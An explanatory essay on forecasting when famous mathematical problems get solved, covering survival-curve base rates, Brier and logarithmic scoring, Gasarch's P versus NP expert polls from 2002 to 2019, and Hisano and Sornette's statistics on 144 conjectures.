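# Base rates for solving famous open problems, and how forecasts of AI mathematics came out

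## What a base rate is and how a forecast is scored

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people believe or suspect to be true but nobody has proved. Conjectures famous enough to have their own names tend to stay open for a long time. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found their data consistent with a rate of about 1% a year, or an average wait of a century. Given that rate, should a forecaster at the end of 2022 have put the chance of artificial intelligence (AI) solving a famous problem within a few years close to zero? The forecaster could have started from the record of past conjectures, or from what AI systems could already do and how fast they were improving. People made dated forecasts in both ways, and by December 2026 the outcomes of many are known.

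### The problems

The best-known list of open problems dates from 24 May 2000. On that day the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced seven Millennium Prize Problems and a prize of $1 million for each, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. The seven are:

- The Riemann hypothesis (1859), about how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution. In technical terms, all the "non-obvious" zeros of a function named after Riemann, the zeta function, have real part 1/2.
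- P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.
- The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of water and air always have well-behaved solutions.
- The Poincaré conjecture, that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a stretched or bent sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point.
- The Hodge conjecture, about how much of the shape of an algebraic equation's solution set further algebraic equations can describe.
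- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which links two ways of counting the solutions of certain cubic equations.
- Yang–Mills and the mass gap, which asks for a proof that some equations of particle physics allow no particles of arbitrarily small mass. Experiments and simulations suggest as much.

Of the Millennium Prize Problems, only the Poincaré conjecture has led to a prize. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made the award in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Part of the delay comes from the institute's rules, under which it considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A forecast that "the problem will be solved by 2005" would therefore have been right if judged by the proof but wrong if judged by the prize.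 To avoid this ambiguity, people who run forecasting questions write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the official answer, and a question resolves when that answer is final. Mathematicians and AI companies announced solutions to Navier–Stokes and Riemann in the autumn of 2026, but the rules allow a prize only two years or more after publication.

Researchers have polled experts about P versus NP since 2002. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates the problem with four hundred students who want one hundred dormitory places. The dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a proposed group of a hundred means looking up at most 4,950 pairs. Finding a suitable group from scratch looks hopeless, because there are more ways to choose a hundred students than there are atoms in the known universe.

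P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, give or take a constant. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short certificate, like the list of a hundred students, that a computer can check within a limit of that kind. Everything in P is also in NP. The open question is whether the classes are the same, and most specialists believe they differ, according to Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin formulated the problem independently in 1971, but Aaronson, in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, points out that the mathematician John Nash nearly stated it in a letter of 1955. In 2026 the problem is therefore 55 or 71 years old, depending on the starting date, and anyone who collects data on how long conjectures last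 has to make choices like this.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Cook observes that because this checking is quick, a practical algorithm showing P = NP would let computers find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, perhaps including the other prize problems. Even without such an algorithm, formal proofs let computers do much of the checking that people would otherwise do. Experts must still confirm that the theorem proved in Lean is the one they had in mind, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

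### Ten invented conjectures

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in past cases, used as a starting estimate for the next case. The past cases make up the reference class. In an invented example, the reference class is ten conjectures. Mathematicians have settled (proved or disproved) four of them, after 10, 20, 50 and 80 years. The other six are still open after 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 95 years.

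Averaging only the four finished waits gives 40 years, which is much too short an estimate of a typical wait because it leaves out six conjectures that have already waited a combined 240 years. Statisticians call these six cases censored, meaning that each one's time-to-proof is unknown but is at least its present age. Run times are censored in the same way when experimenters stop a computer program at a time limit, because they learn only that the program needed longer than the limit. Researchers did this in *Too much information* (2022) with programs that search for solutions to logical formulas.

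The usual remedy, which those researchers also used, is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It produces a survival curve, which shows the share of conjectures still open a given number of years after someone posed them. At each age when mathematicians settled a conjecture, the curve loses a fraction of its height equal to the number settled at that age divided by the number still open just before it.

| Age in years | Conjectures that reached this age still open | Settled at this age | Share still open afterwards |
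|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 79% × 2/3 = 52.5% |
| 80 | 2 | 1 | 52.5% × 1/2 = 26% |

The conjecture that is now 15 years old counts among the ten at age 10, then drops out of the table without lowering the curve. The last two steps are based on three and two conjectures respectively, so they are very uncertain. Real data have the same problem, because few conjectures are old enough to provide much evidence about long waits.

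The hazard rate is the chance that a conjecture still open today gets settled within the next year. If that chance is the same at every age, the best estimate is the number of settled conjectures divided by the total years that all the conjectures, settled or not, have spent open. With 4 settled conjectures that were open for a total of 160 years, and unsettled ones that have been open for a total of 240 years so far, the estimate is 4 / (160 + 240), or 1% a year.

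If the hazard is a constant 1%, a conjecture that is still open has a 1% chance of being settled each year, however long it has been open. The mean wait is 1/0.01 = 100 years. The share still open after *t* years is 0.99^*t*, so half the conjectures are settled after about 69 years, which is the half-life. The mean is longer than the half-life because a few conjectures stay open for centuries, with 13% still open after 200 years and 5% after 300.

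Under a constant hazard, a conjecture that has stood for 95 years is as likely to be solved in the next year as one posed last week. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019), a blog post by Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, contrasts this with an argument in which age does matter. Suppose you come across a conjecture at a random moment of its life. There is a 75% chance that the moment falls within the first three quarters of that life, in which case the time remaining is at least a third of the time already elapsed. So an 87-year-old conjecture has a 75% chance of lasting at least another 29 years. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives nearly the same figure (0.99^29 is 74.7%), but the estimates differ more for older conjectures. At age 300, the random-moment argument still gives a 75% chance of lasting another century, while the constant hazard gives 37%. The weak point of the random-moment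 argument is its assumption that the moment is random, since people mostly hear of a problem for a reason.

The choice of reference class can change the answer as much as the choice of formula. Suppose the invented conjectures with waits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years are about networks and the other five are about whole numbers. Two of the network conjectures are settled in 100 years of waiting, a rate of 2% a year, and two of the number conjectures are settled in 300 years, a rate of 0.67%. A forecaster facing a new conjecture about networks could defend 2% or the 1% rate for all ten conjectures, and two settled cases are too few to decide between them.

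### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Checking it takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 20% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 20% chance, about four should happen. The actual count can vary a good deal by chance. Even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the events are independent, the count will be from two to six only 84% of the time.

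Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

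The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on average. Forecasting 30% every time, the base rate for those occasions, would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double today's, which would be 0.095 and 0.21.) Comparing the two scores shows how much the forecaster knew beyond the general frequency of rain.

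Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by stating something other than their real belief. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 20%, 0.20 if they report 0%, and 0.25 if they report 50%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if reporting one's real belief gives a better expected score than any other forecast.

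The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, a unit from information theory. An outcome given a 50% probability scores one bit, 25% two bits, and 12.5% three. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, relate the score to data compression, where better probabilities shorten the message needed to record what happened.

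| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for unlikely events, and base-rate forecasts about famous problems tend to concern such events. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises from 6.6 bits to 10. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends the logarithmic score for earthquake forecasts where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and finds the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.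 According to Waghmare and Ziegel, two large public forecasting sites use different scores, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score. Metaculus reverses the sign, so higher is better. Its *Scores FAQ* gives 0 for full confidence in the true outcome and minus infinity for ruling it out.

### How much a few outcomes can prove

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens. The forecast scores badly, but a well-calibrated forecaster should see this happen in one of every twenty such forecasts. Suppose someone was 90% sure beforehand that the forecaster was well calibrated, and the alternative was that the forecaster's "5%" events really happen 25% of the time. The event is five times as likely under the alternative, so the odds that the forecaster is well calibrated fall from 9:1 to 9:5, which is still a 64% chance. If the forecast had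 been 0.1%, the event would have been 250 times as likely under the same alternative, and that chance would have fallen to about 3%.

More outcomes help if they are independent. Three independent surprises, each forecast at 5%, would take the forecaster in the example from 90% to under 7%. The sum of a forecaster's logarithmic scores measures how likely the forecaster thought the whole set of outcomes was, but only if the events are independent, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes.

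Forecasts about AI and mathematics are unlikely to meet that condition, because many of them depend on how good AI becomes. If five milestones each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of all five happening would be 1 in 100,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a general breakthrough, and each milestone has an 82% chance with the breakthrough and a 2% chance without it. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all five happening is now about 1 in 27. The five outcomes then provide about as much evidence on whether 10% was the right number as 1.4 independent outcomes would, so missing all five is closer to making one mistake than five.

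### Counting past cases, or reasoning from the present one

Counting needs no knowledge of the particular problem, and its great merit is that a forecaster cannot easily argue the number up or down. Reasoning from the details uses the information that counting ignores. For P versus NP, the details look discouraging. Cook describes how programmers with strong commercial motives have spent decades looking for fast algorithms that would show P = NP, without success. Diagonalization, a classic technique for proving that problems are hard, appears unable to prove that P and NP differ. Such proofs generally stay valid if every computer is given the answers to some fixed set of extra questions, and researchers have found a set of questions for which P and NP become equal. Someone who knew this in 2022 might well have put the chance of a solution below 1% a year.

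Other evidence from the same time supported a higher forecast. AI systems were getting better at mathematics tests, and a forecaster could extend that trend into the future, a method called trend extrapolation. But test scores are hard to convert into a probability of solving an open problem, because test questions have known answers and nobody could say what score would correspond to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The count of settled conjectures also has a limitation: people had done nearly all the work behind them, so it gives a rate for human mathematics.

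At the end of 2022, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open. If each had a 1% chance of being settled each year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody would settle at least one by the end of 2026 was 1 − 0.99^24, or 21%. The chance for any particular one was 4%. The chance that AI would do it was lower, depending on how much of the work one expected people to do without it. If AI sped up mathematics enough to double the yearly chance for each problem, the 21% would become 38%, and a tenfold increase would make it 92%. Two people who agreed about every past conjecture could still give forecasts that far apart, because they could disagree about how much AI would raise the yearly chance, which can't be estimated from past conjectures.

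## Expert polls on P versus NP, 2002 to 2019

Base rates from past conjectures leave out what specialists know about a particular problem. A forecaster can try to capture that knowledge by asking them when they expect it to be solved. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, did this for P versus NP in polls he published in 2002, 2012 and 2019. Individual mathematicians had made such forecasts long before, and two of those forecasts are precise enough to check.

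### Hilbert's ranking and Sipser's bet

In a lecture in 1919 or 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three unsolved problems by how long he expected them to last. Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* quotes the story from Constance Reid's biography of Hilbert. Hilbert hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself, because mathematicians had recently made a lot of progress on it. He said the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. But he said nobody there would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

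Hilbert had the order backwards when he predicted in a 1919 lecture that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved first, Fermat's Last Theorem second and the transcendence of 2^√2 last. Alexander Gelfond found a method in 1929 that covered some numbers of the same type as 2^√2, and Rodion Kuzmin extended it to 2^√2 itself in 1930, according to Haristoy and Oudet in *Autour du septième problème de Hilbert*. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had heard the lecture as a student, found his own proof at about the same time. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, when a listener aged twenty in 1919 would have been 95. The Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2024, more than eighty years after Hilbert's death.

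Three problems are a small sample, and a random ranking of them would also be exactly backwards one time in six. Still, Hilbert was optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis because of recent progress, and that reason misled him. A new idea solved the problem that had seen no progress when he put it on his list in 1900.

The other forecast had money on it. Michael Sipser, later the author of a standard textbook on the theory of computation, started as a graduate student at Berkeley in 1974, three years after Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed P versus NP. The problem was new and few people had tried it, so he expected a proof within a decade or two, according to The Tech's *A Life Dedicated to Four Symbols* (2025). He bet a fellow student an ounce of gold that somebody would prove P≠NP by the end of the century. The other student was Leonard Adleman, who went on to co-invent the RSA encryption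 system. He took the bet because he thought the problem "just not ripe for any resolution", as he told the author of MIT Technology Review's *Is Encryption Doomed?*

Early in 2000 Sipser sent Adleman a gold coin, having lost a bet that P versus NP would be solved by the end of the century. He could have waited another year, since people disagreed about whether the century ended with 1999 or 2000, but he saw no solution coming. Base rates alone favored Adleman, because a problem with a 1% chance of being solved each year has a 78% chance of staying open for 25 years. In 2002 Sipser told Gasarch that he would make no more bets, but he would "go out on a limb" and guess that the problem would be solved around 2025.

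### How Gasarch ran the polls

Gasarch published all three polls in *SIGACT News*, a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists. By his later account, people answered them in 2001, 2011 and 2018, the year before each was published. Gasarch (2002) explains in *The P=?NP Poll* that he posted the first poll's questions to theory newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he happened to have. Exactly 100 people replied. In 2011 he asked more than 200 people by email and through a blog, and 152 replied. In 2018 he used SurveyMonkey and got 124 replies, as Gasarch (2019) reports in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

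The 2002 article lists three questions: when respondents thought P versus NP would be resolved, how, and with what techniques. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, reproduced the 2011 wording in his blog post *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*. The questions included "Do you think P=NP or not?", with a note that other answers were welcome, and "When do you think it will be resolved?" Others covered techniques and whether the problem still mattered now that programs could solve many practical cases. The 2018 version had seventeen questions, starting with "Does P=NP?" and "When Will P=?NP Be Resolved?"

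Gasarch does not appear to have defined "resolved". In the 2002 poll, Francisco Antonio Doria answered 2005 because he expected somebody to show that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot decide the question. In 2018 William Hoza expected a similar result, a proof that nobody can prove P≠NP, but answered "never".

Gasarch sorted the dates mostly into ten-year bins. The table below merges the bins for the 22nd century because he divided them differently in each poll.

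| Predicted date | 2002 poll | 2012 poll | 2019 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2019 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2029 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 2030–2039 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 2040–2049 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 2050–2059 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 2060–2069 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 2070–2079 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 2080–2089 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2090–2099 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2100–2199 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| 2200–3000 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4000–4100 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
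| "Long time" | 0 | 22 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Don't know, or no date | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum of the bins | 100 | 130 | 132 |
| People who replied | 100 | 152 | 124 |

The bins for 2012 and 2019 do not add up to the number of respondents. For 2012, Gasarch also gives totals of 81 answers before 2100 and 63 after. With the eight people who did not know, that makes 152, so 21 of the 22 answers missing from the bins belong after 2100. For 2019, he gives totals of 84 before 2100 and 40 after, but the bins after 2100 hold 51. Two of those bins (4000–4100 and "never") each hold 11, which equals the excess, so he may have entered the same 11 people twice. The calculations that follow use his totals and leave out people who gave no date, so they cover 79 people in 2002, 144 in 2012 and 124 in 2019.

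### How the dates have held up

P versus NP was still open in December 2026, so every date before then was too early. In the 2002 poll, 17 people named a date up to 2019. Another 13 chose the 2020s, and the comments Gasarch printed show that at least eight of those meant 2020 or 2025. So between 25 and 30 of the 79, or 32% to 38%, were already wrong. They included leading researchers such as Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, who expected a solution within about ten years, and László Lovász and Neil Immerman, who both said 2017.

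Only two people in the 2012 poll named a date before 2020. Gasarch's figures do not break down the 17 answers for the 2020s by year, so between 2 and 19 forecasts (1% to 13%) are already wrong. In the 2019 poll, the number may be zero. Hal Gabow answered "2018–2029" and Peter Shor "2050–2059", which suggests that people were choosing from ranges. If so, the 26 who chose the earliest range have until the end of 2029.

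P versus NP is still open, so the only forecasts that can have been proved wrong are those whose dates have passed. Twenty-five years without a solution is also weak evidence about the underlying rate. A problem with a 1.7% chance of being solved each year, roughly what the 2002 answers imply, has a 65% chance of staying open for 25 years. At 0.5% a year, the chance is 88%. The wait therefore favours the lower rate by only about 1.35 to 1.

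The median predicted date for solving P versus NP did not move steadily later from poll to poll, as it should have if experts were simply pushing the date back as each deadline passed. It was between 2036 and 2039 in the 2002 poll, about 2080 in the 2012 poll and about 2050 in the 2019 poll. The 2002 range comes from the 40th of 79 answers, which is the latest one in the 2030s and so can't be earlier than Clyde Kruskal's answer of 2036. Much of the jump in 2012 comes from the 22 people who said only that it would take a long time. Among the answers that fall in a dated bin, the medians are in the 2030s, the 2050s and the 2040s.

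Gasarch found the optimism of the 2019 poll amazing because there had been little or no progress on the problem since 2012. The optimism would be less strange if the problem had the same chance of being solved each year while it remained open, because the median date should then move back by a year every year. The median dates in the 2002 and 2019 polls were about 35 and 32 years away. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, answered 2050 in the 2002 poll. In 2018 he said that solutions follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at a constant average rate, and that he would therefore always say 50 years.

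Of four other people whose forecasts can be followed over time, three moved their dates later and one kept his. Jeff Hirst recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure", but in the 2002 poll he said 2100. In 1975 Jim Owings expected a solution by 2000, and he later predicted none within fifty years and perhaps none ever. Kruskal kept his original date of 2036 in 2018, so that he could "be wrong only once". Gasarch's date moved from 2100 to between 200 and 400 years away in *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (Gasarch 2011), and then to 2525 in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (Gasarch 2019). He took the year 2525 from a pop song, but he expected a long wait because he thought the best comparison was Fermat's Last Theorem, with P versus NP now about where Fermat's problem stood in the mid-1600s.

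### Reasons people gave

Many of those who expected an early solution thought the problem was young rather than hard. John Conway, who predicted 2030, thought that mathematicians had come late to the theory and had not yet developed ways to prove that computations are hard. Gabow expected an early solution because so many clever people were working on the problem. Gasarch asked whether that meant the Riemann hypothesis would be solved soon too. Ken Regan estimated that people had already put as many hours of thought into P versus NP in thirty-odd years as into Fermat's Last Theorem in three centuries, and he predicted a solution between 2030 and 2040.

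Some respondents argued for a late date by comparing P versus NP with old problems. Jeffrey Ullman compared it with the four-colour theorem and guessed a hundred years. Jin-Yi Cai, who said 2100, saw no substantial progress in the thirty years since Cook and Levin. Alexander Razborov agreed that nobody had any idea which approach might work, but did not base a date on that. He noted that other great problems had been solved gradually, sometimes over centuries, and that P versus NP might not be old enough yet.

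A few respondents expected computers to play a part. In the 2002 poll, Doron Zeilberger predicted a computer-assisted proof by 2020, with ideas that only computers could analyse. In 2018, Ryan Krusinga thought advances in AI would bring a solution sooner than people expected, even if machines with general intelligence proved impractical. Tom Schaefer leaned towards a machine solving it on its own. Bogdan Grechuk predicted that in twenty years mathematicians' only part in proving theorems would be to press a button. In *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019), Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve P versus NP, but he expected one to be running his poll in ten years.

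### Why agreement on the answer says little about the date

Respondents agreed much more about which way the question would come out than about when.

| Answer | 2002 poll | 2012 poll | 2019 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| P≠NP | 61 (61%) | 126 (83%) | 109 (88%) |
| P=NP | 9 (9%) | 12 (8%) | 15 (12%) |
| Anything else, including no opinion | 30 (30%) | 14 (9%) | 0 |
| P≠NP among those who took a side | 87% | 91% | 88% |

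The rise from 61% to 88% came from a drop in the number of people who took no side, while the bottom row of the table stayed nearly flat. In 2018 the web form offered little besides yes and no. Gasarch suspected that people felt obliged to tick a box, although he also thought the field had matured.

He reports that 99% of the respondents he knew to have thought seriously about the problem said P≠NP, against 87% of the rest. He does not say how many of these experts there were, but his other percentages fit a group of about a dozen. On whether computers can factor whole numbers quickly, the experts split 31%, 62% and 7%, which is close to 4, 8 and 1 out of 13. One dissenter in a group that small would be about 8%, so 99% probably means that all of them agreed. Similarly, on another question he gives 98% in the article and "all" on his blog.

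Among the same experts, 55% thought the problem would be solved before 2100, compared with 69% of the other respondents. Gasarch adds that both groups were confident about the answer but not about the date.

Most of the evidence for P≠NP has no bearing on how close a proof is. Richard Karp, who showed that many familiar problems are among the hardest in NP, said his only argument for P≠NP was that every attempt to find fast algorithms had failed. Those failures make it more likely that no such algorithm exists, but they do not show how to prove it. In 2011, Aaronson was almost certain that P≠NP, but he said he did not know whether to expect a proof in decades, centuries or millennia, because it would depend on knowledge that nobody had yet.

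In the 2002 poll, Marius Zimand predicted that if P=NP, somebody would prove it within ten years, and if P≠NP, nobody would prove it for at least a hundred. A single algorithm could show that P=NP, whereas a proof of P≠NP has to rule out every possible algorithm. In 2018 Gasarch tested how people weighed this difference in difficulty against their own view of the answer. He asked those who believed P≠NP to imagine that three respected theorists had announced that the problem was solved, without saying which way. Of 89 people, 72 stuck with P≠NP and 17 switched to P=NP.

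Switching can be rational. Suppose someone is 90% sure that P≠NP. They think a proof has a 0.1% chance of appearing this year if P≠NP, and an algorithm has a 2% chance if P=NP. Before the knock, the chance of hearing about a proof is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the chance of hearing about an algorithm is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Once they learn that one of the two has happened, the probability of P=NP rises from 10% to 0.002 / 0.0029, or 69%. Gasarch said he would switch because he was surer that a proof was far away than that P≠NP. Several people who did not switch pointed out that the three theorists he had named all believed P≠NP, so the scenario contained a hint.

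Experts have also been wrong about the answers to open problems, and Lipton (2010) collected examples in *Guessing the Truth*. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that, for n above 3, no nth power is the sum of two or more but fewer than n positive nth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5. In complexity theory, most specialists believed that a computer that can guess but has very little memory could not confirm that two points in a network are unconnected, until Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi showed that it could. Lipton picked these cases because the experts had been wrong, so they do not give a rate of error. They do suggest that a problem can stay open for a long time because most people are trying to prove the false side. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020), Lipton thought this might be happening with P versus NP.

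### The yearly rate behind each poll

Comparing the polls with base rates requires converting the forecast dates into a hazard rate. If a share *s* of respondents expect a solution within *n* years, the constant yearly rate that gives a probability of *s* over those years is 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*n*). In the 2002 poll, 62 of 79 respondents named a date before 2100, 98 years away, so the rate is 1 − (17/79)^(1/98), or 1.6% a year. The table repeats the calculation with the share who expected a solution before 2030.

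| Poll | Date already passed by December 2026 | Median date | Yearly rate from dates before 2030 | Yearly rate from dates before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 32–38% | 2036–2039 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2012 | 1–13% | about 2080 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 2019 | 0–21% | about 2050 | 2.1% | 1.4% |

In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 55% of the experts expected a solution before 2100, which implies a 1.0% chance each year. Among the other respondents, 69% did, which implies 1.4%. The experts' figure matches the 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette found for conjectures in general, but it comes from about a dozen people, six or seven of whom expected a solution by then.

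These rates come from treating many single guesses as one probability forecast, but people do not all mean the same thing by a date. Some who say 2050 mean that there is an even chance of a solution by then. Shor meant that he did not expect one earlier, because he thought nobody could predict more than thirty years ahead.

Robert Tarjan, another of the field's best-known figures, came closest to stating a rate. In the 2002 poll he put the problem's half-life at 25 to 50 more years, which implies a 1.4% to 2.7% chance of a solution each year and a 74% to 93% chance by 2100. Yet in the same sentence he said that he wouldn't bet on a solution by then. He may have meant that he would bet only at very good odds, or he may not have worked out what his half-life implied. If Tarjan's two answers can differ this much, a date alone from any other respondent is a rough guide to their beliefs.

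### How far to trust the polls

The polls did not use random samples. They reached people whose addresses Gasarch had or who read the newsgroups and the blog, and those who cared enough to reply may not be representative. The number of replies fell from 152 to 124 even though the form had become easier to fill in.

The respondents also changed, so differences between polls may reflect who answered. One sign of this is the answers to a question about whether there are yes-or-no problems that computers can solve in polynomial time only by making random choices. In the 2012 poll, all 13 people who answered it believed there are no such problems. In the 2019 poll, only 61 of 94 did, although practically all of the experts still thought so. Gasarch suspected that more non-experts had taken part in 2019. Of the 94 people who stated their highest degree in that poll, 61 had a doctorate.

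Some of the people best placed to say when the problem would be solved declined to. In the 2002 poll, Avi Wigderson told Gasarch that too little was known even to guess, and Andrew Yao said he had no educated guess. The implied rate is 1.6% a year if the 21 people who gave no date in that poll are left out, and 1.0% if they are all counted as expecting a solution after 2100. Leaving out both those 21 and the five people who said "never" gives 1.8%. Gasarch's totals for the 2019 poll put everyone either before or after 2100, probably more because of the form than because respondents had become more certain.

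Some answers were jokes. One person in the 2019 poll predicted the day after his or her own death, and another answered "When I solve it!" In the 2002 poll, Donald Knuth said the solution would come by 2048 or 4096, both powers of two. Mitsunori Ogihara gave the year 3000, along with a short story about builders finding notes under a dead genius's floor. Most joke answers give dates far in the future, so they have little effect on the median, but they count in full when the share of answers before 2100 is converted into a rate.

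The respondents had nothing to gain by being right. Gasarch did not ask for probabilities or score the answers, and many respondents would be dead before the date they predicted. Stephen Fenner, who answered "never" in the 2002 poll, came closest to betting on his answer. He said he would bet $5,000 that the problem would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten years, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three bets. The shrinking stakes show that his confidence declined with time, but he did not say what odds he wanted, so his probabilities can't be worked out.

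Gasarch presented the polls as records of opinion, not as forecasts to rely on. He wrote in 2002 that his survey did not bring anyone closer to knowing when the problem would be solved, and called it an attempt at "an objective report on the subjective opinion of this era". In 2019 he gave the same reason for thinking the poll was still worth running.

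## How long famous conjectures stay open: the statistics of 2010 to 2020

Respondents to Gasarch's polls drew on what they knew about P versus NP. A forecaster can also ignore the problem's content and ask how long other famous conjectures took to settle. Three attempts at this appeared between 2010 and 2020, and a 2019 blog post compared one of them with a rule that uses only a problem's age.

### Eighteen solved problems

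At the end of 2010, New Scientist put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50%. According to Hisano and Sornette, Samuel Arbesman, who studies how scientific knowledge grows, and the journalist Rachel Courtland based this estimate on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open. They built a curve showing the share of these problems solved within any given number of years. If they counted the age of P versus NP from 1971, it would be 53 years old in 2024, so about half of the 18 problems must have taken 53 years or less.

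A 50% chance of a solution within 53 years is equivalent to 1.3% a year. But P versus NP had already been open for 39 of those years when the article appeared, so anyone who read the article as giving a 50% chance of a solution by 2024 was accepting a rate of 4.8% a year over the remaining 14.

The list also left out every problem that was still open, which makes waits look too short. If mathematicians had posed 100 conjectures fifty years ago, and each had a 1% chance of being solved every year, they would have solved about 39 by now. Those 39 would have taken 23 years on average, but the expected wait across all 100 would be 100 years.

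One reader raised this objection in the comments on the magazine's website, and another replied that the method was "certainly not flawed". In February 2011 New Scientist printed a different criticism. D. Bolton argued that using old waiting times to predict new ones assumes that the conditions for solving problems have stayed the same, but there are now far more mathematicians, and they have better tools.

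### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

Hisano and Sornette, at ETH Zurich, wanted a longer list that included open problems. They took Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and looked up the year each one was posed and the year it was settled, if it had been, going back to the original source where they could. They dropped 16 conjectures with uncertain dates. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012, leaving 84 open. Hisano and Sornette conceded that they could hardly show the list was representative, but thought it better to use the available data than to do nothing.

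They did not use the Kaplan–Meier method. They drew one curve for the waits of the 60 settled conjectures and another for the ages of the 84 open ones, and used a theorem about recurring events to connect the two. If people pose conjectures at a steady pace, the number of open conjectures that are *t* years old is proportional to the share of all conjectures that last at least *t* years. Write *S*(*t*) for that share, *B*(*t*) for the share of open conjectures older than *t*, and *m* for the average wait. Then

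*S*(*t*) = −*m* × d*B*/d*t*.

(The paper prints the equation with *S* and *B* exchanged.) When the hazard rate is constant, *S* and *B* are the same curve, so the ages of the open conjectures should have the same distribution as the waits of the settled ones. Comparing the two curves therefore tests whether the hazard rate is constant.

The number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. World population grew by about 1.8% a year over a similar period. Hisano and Sornette used it as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, while noting that this probably understates how fast that number grew.

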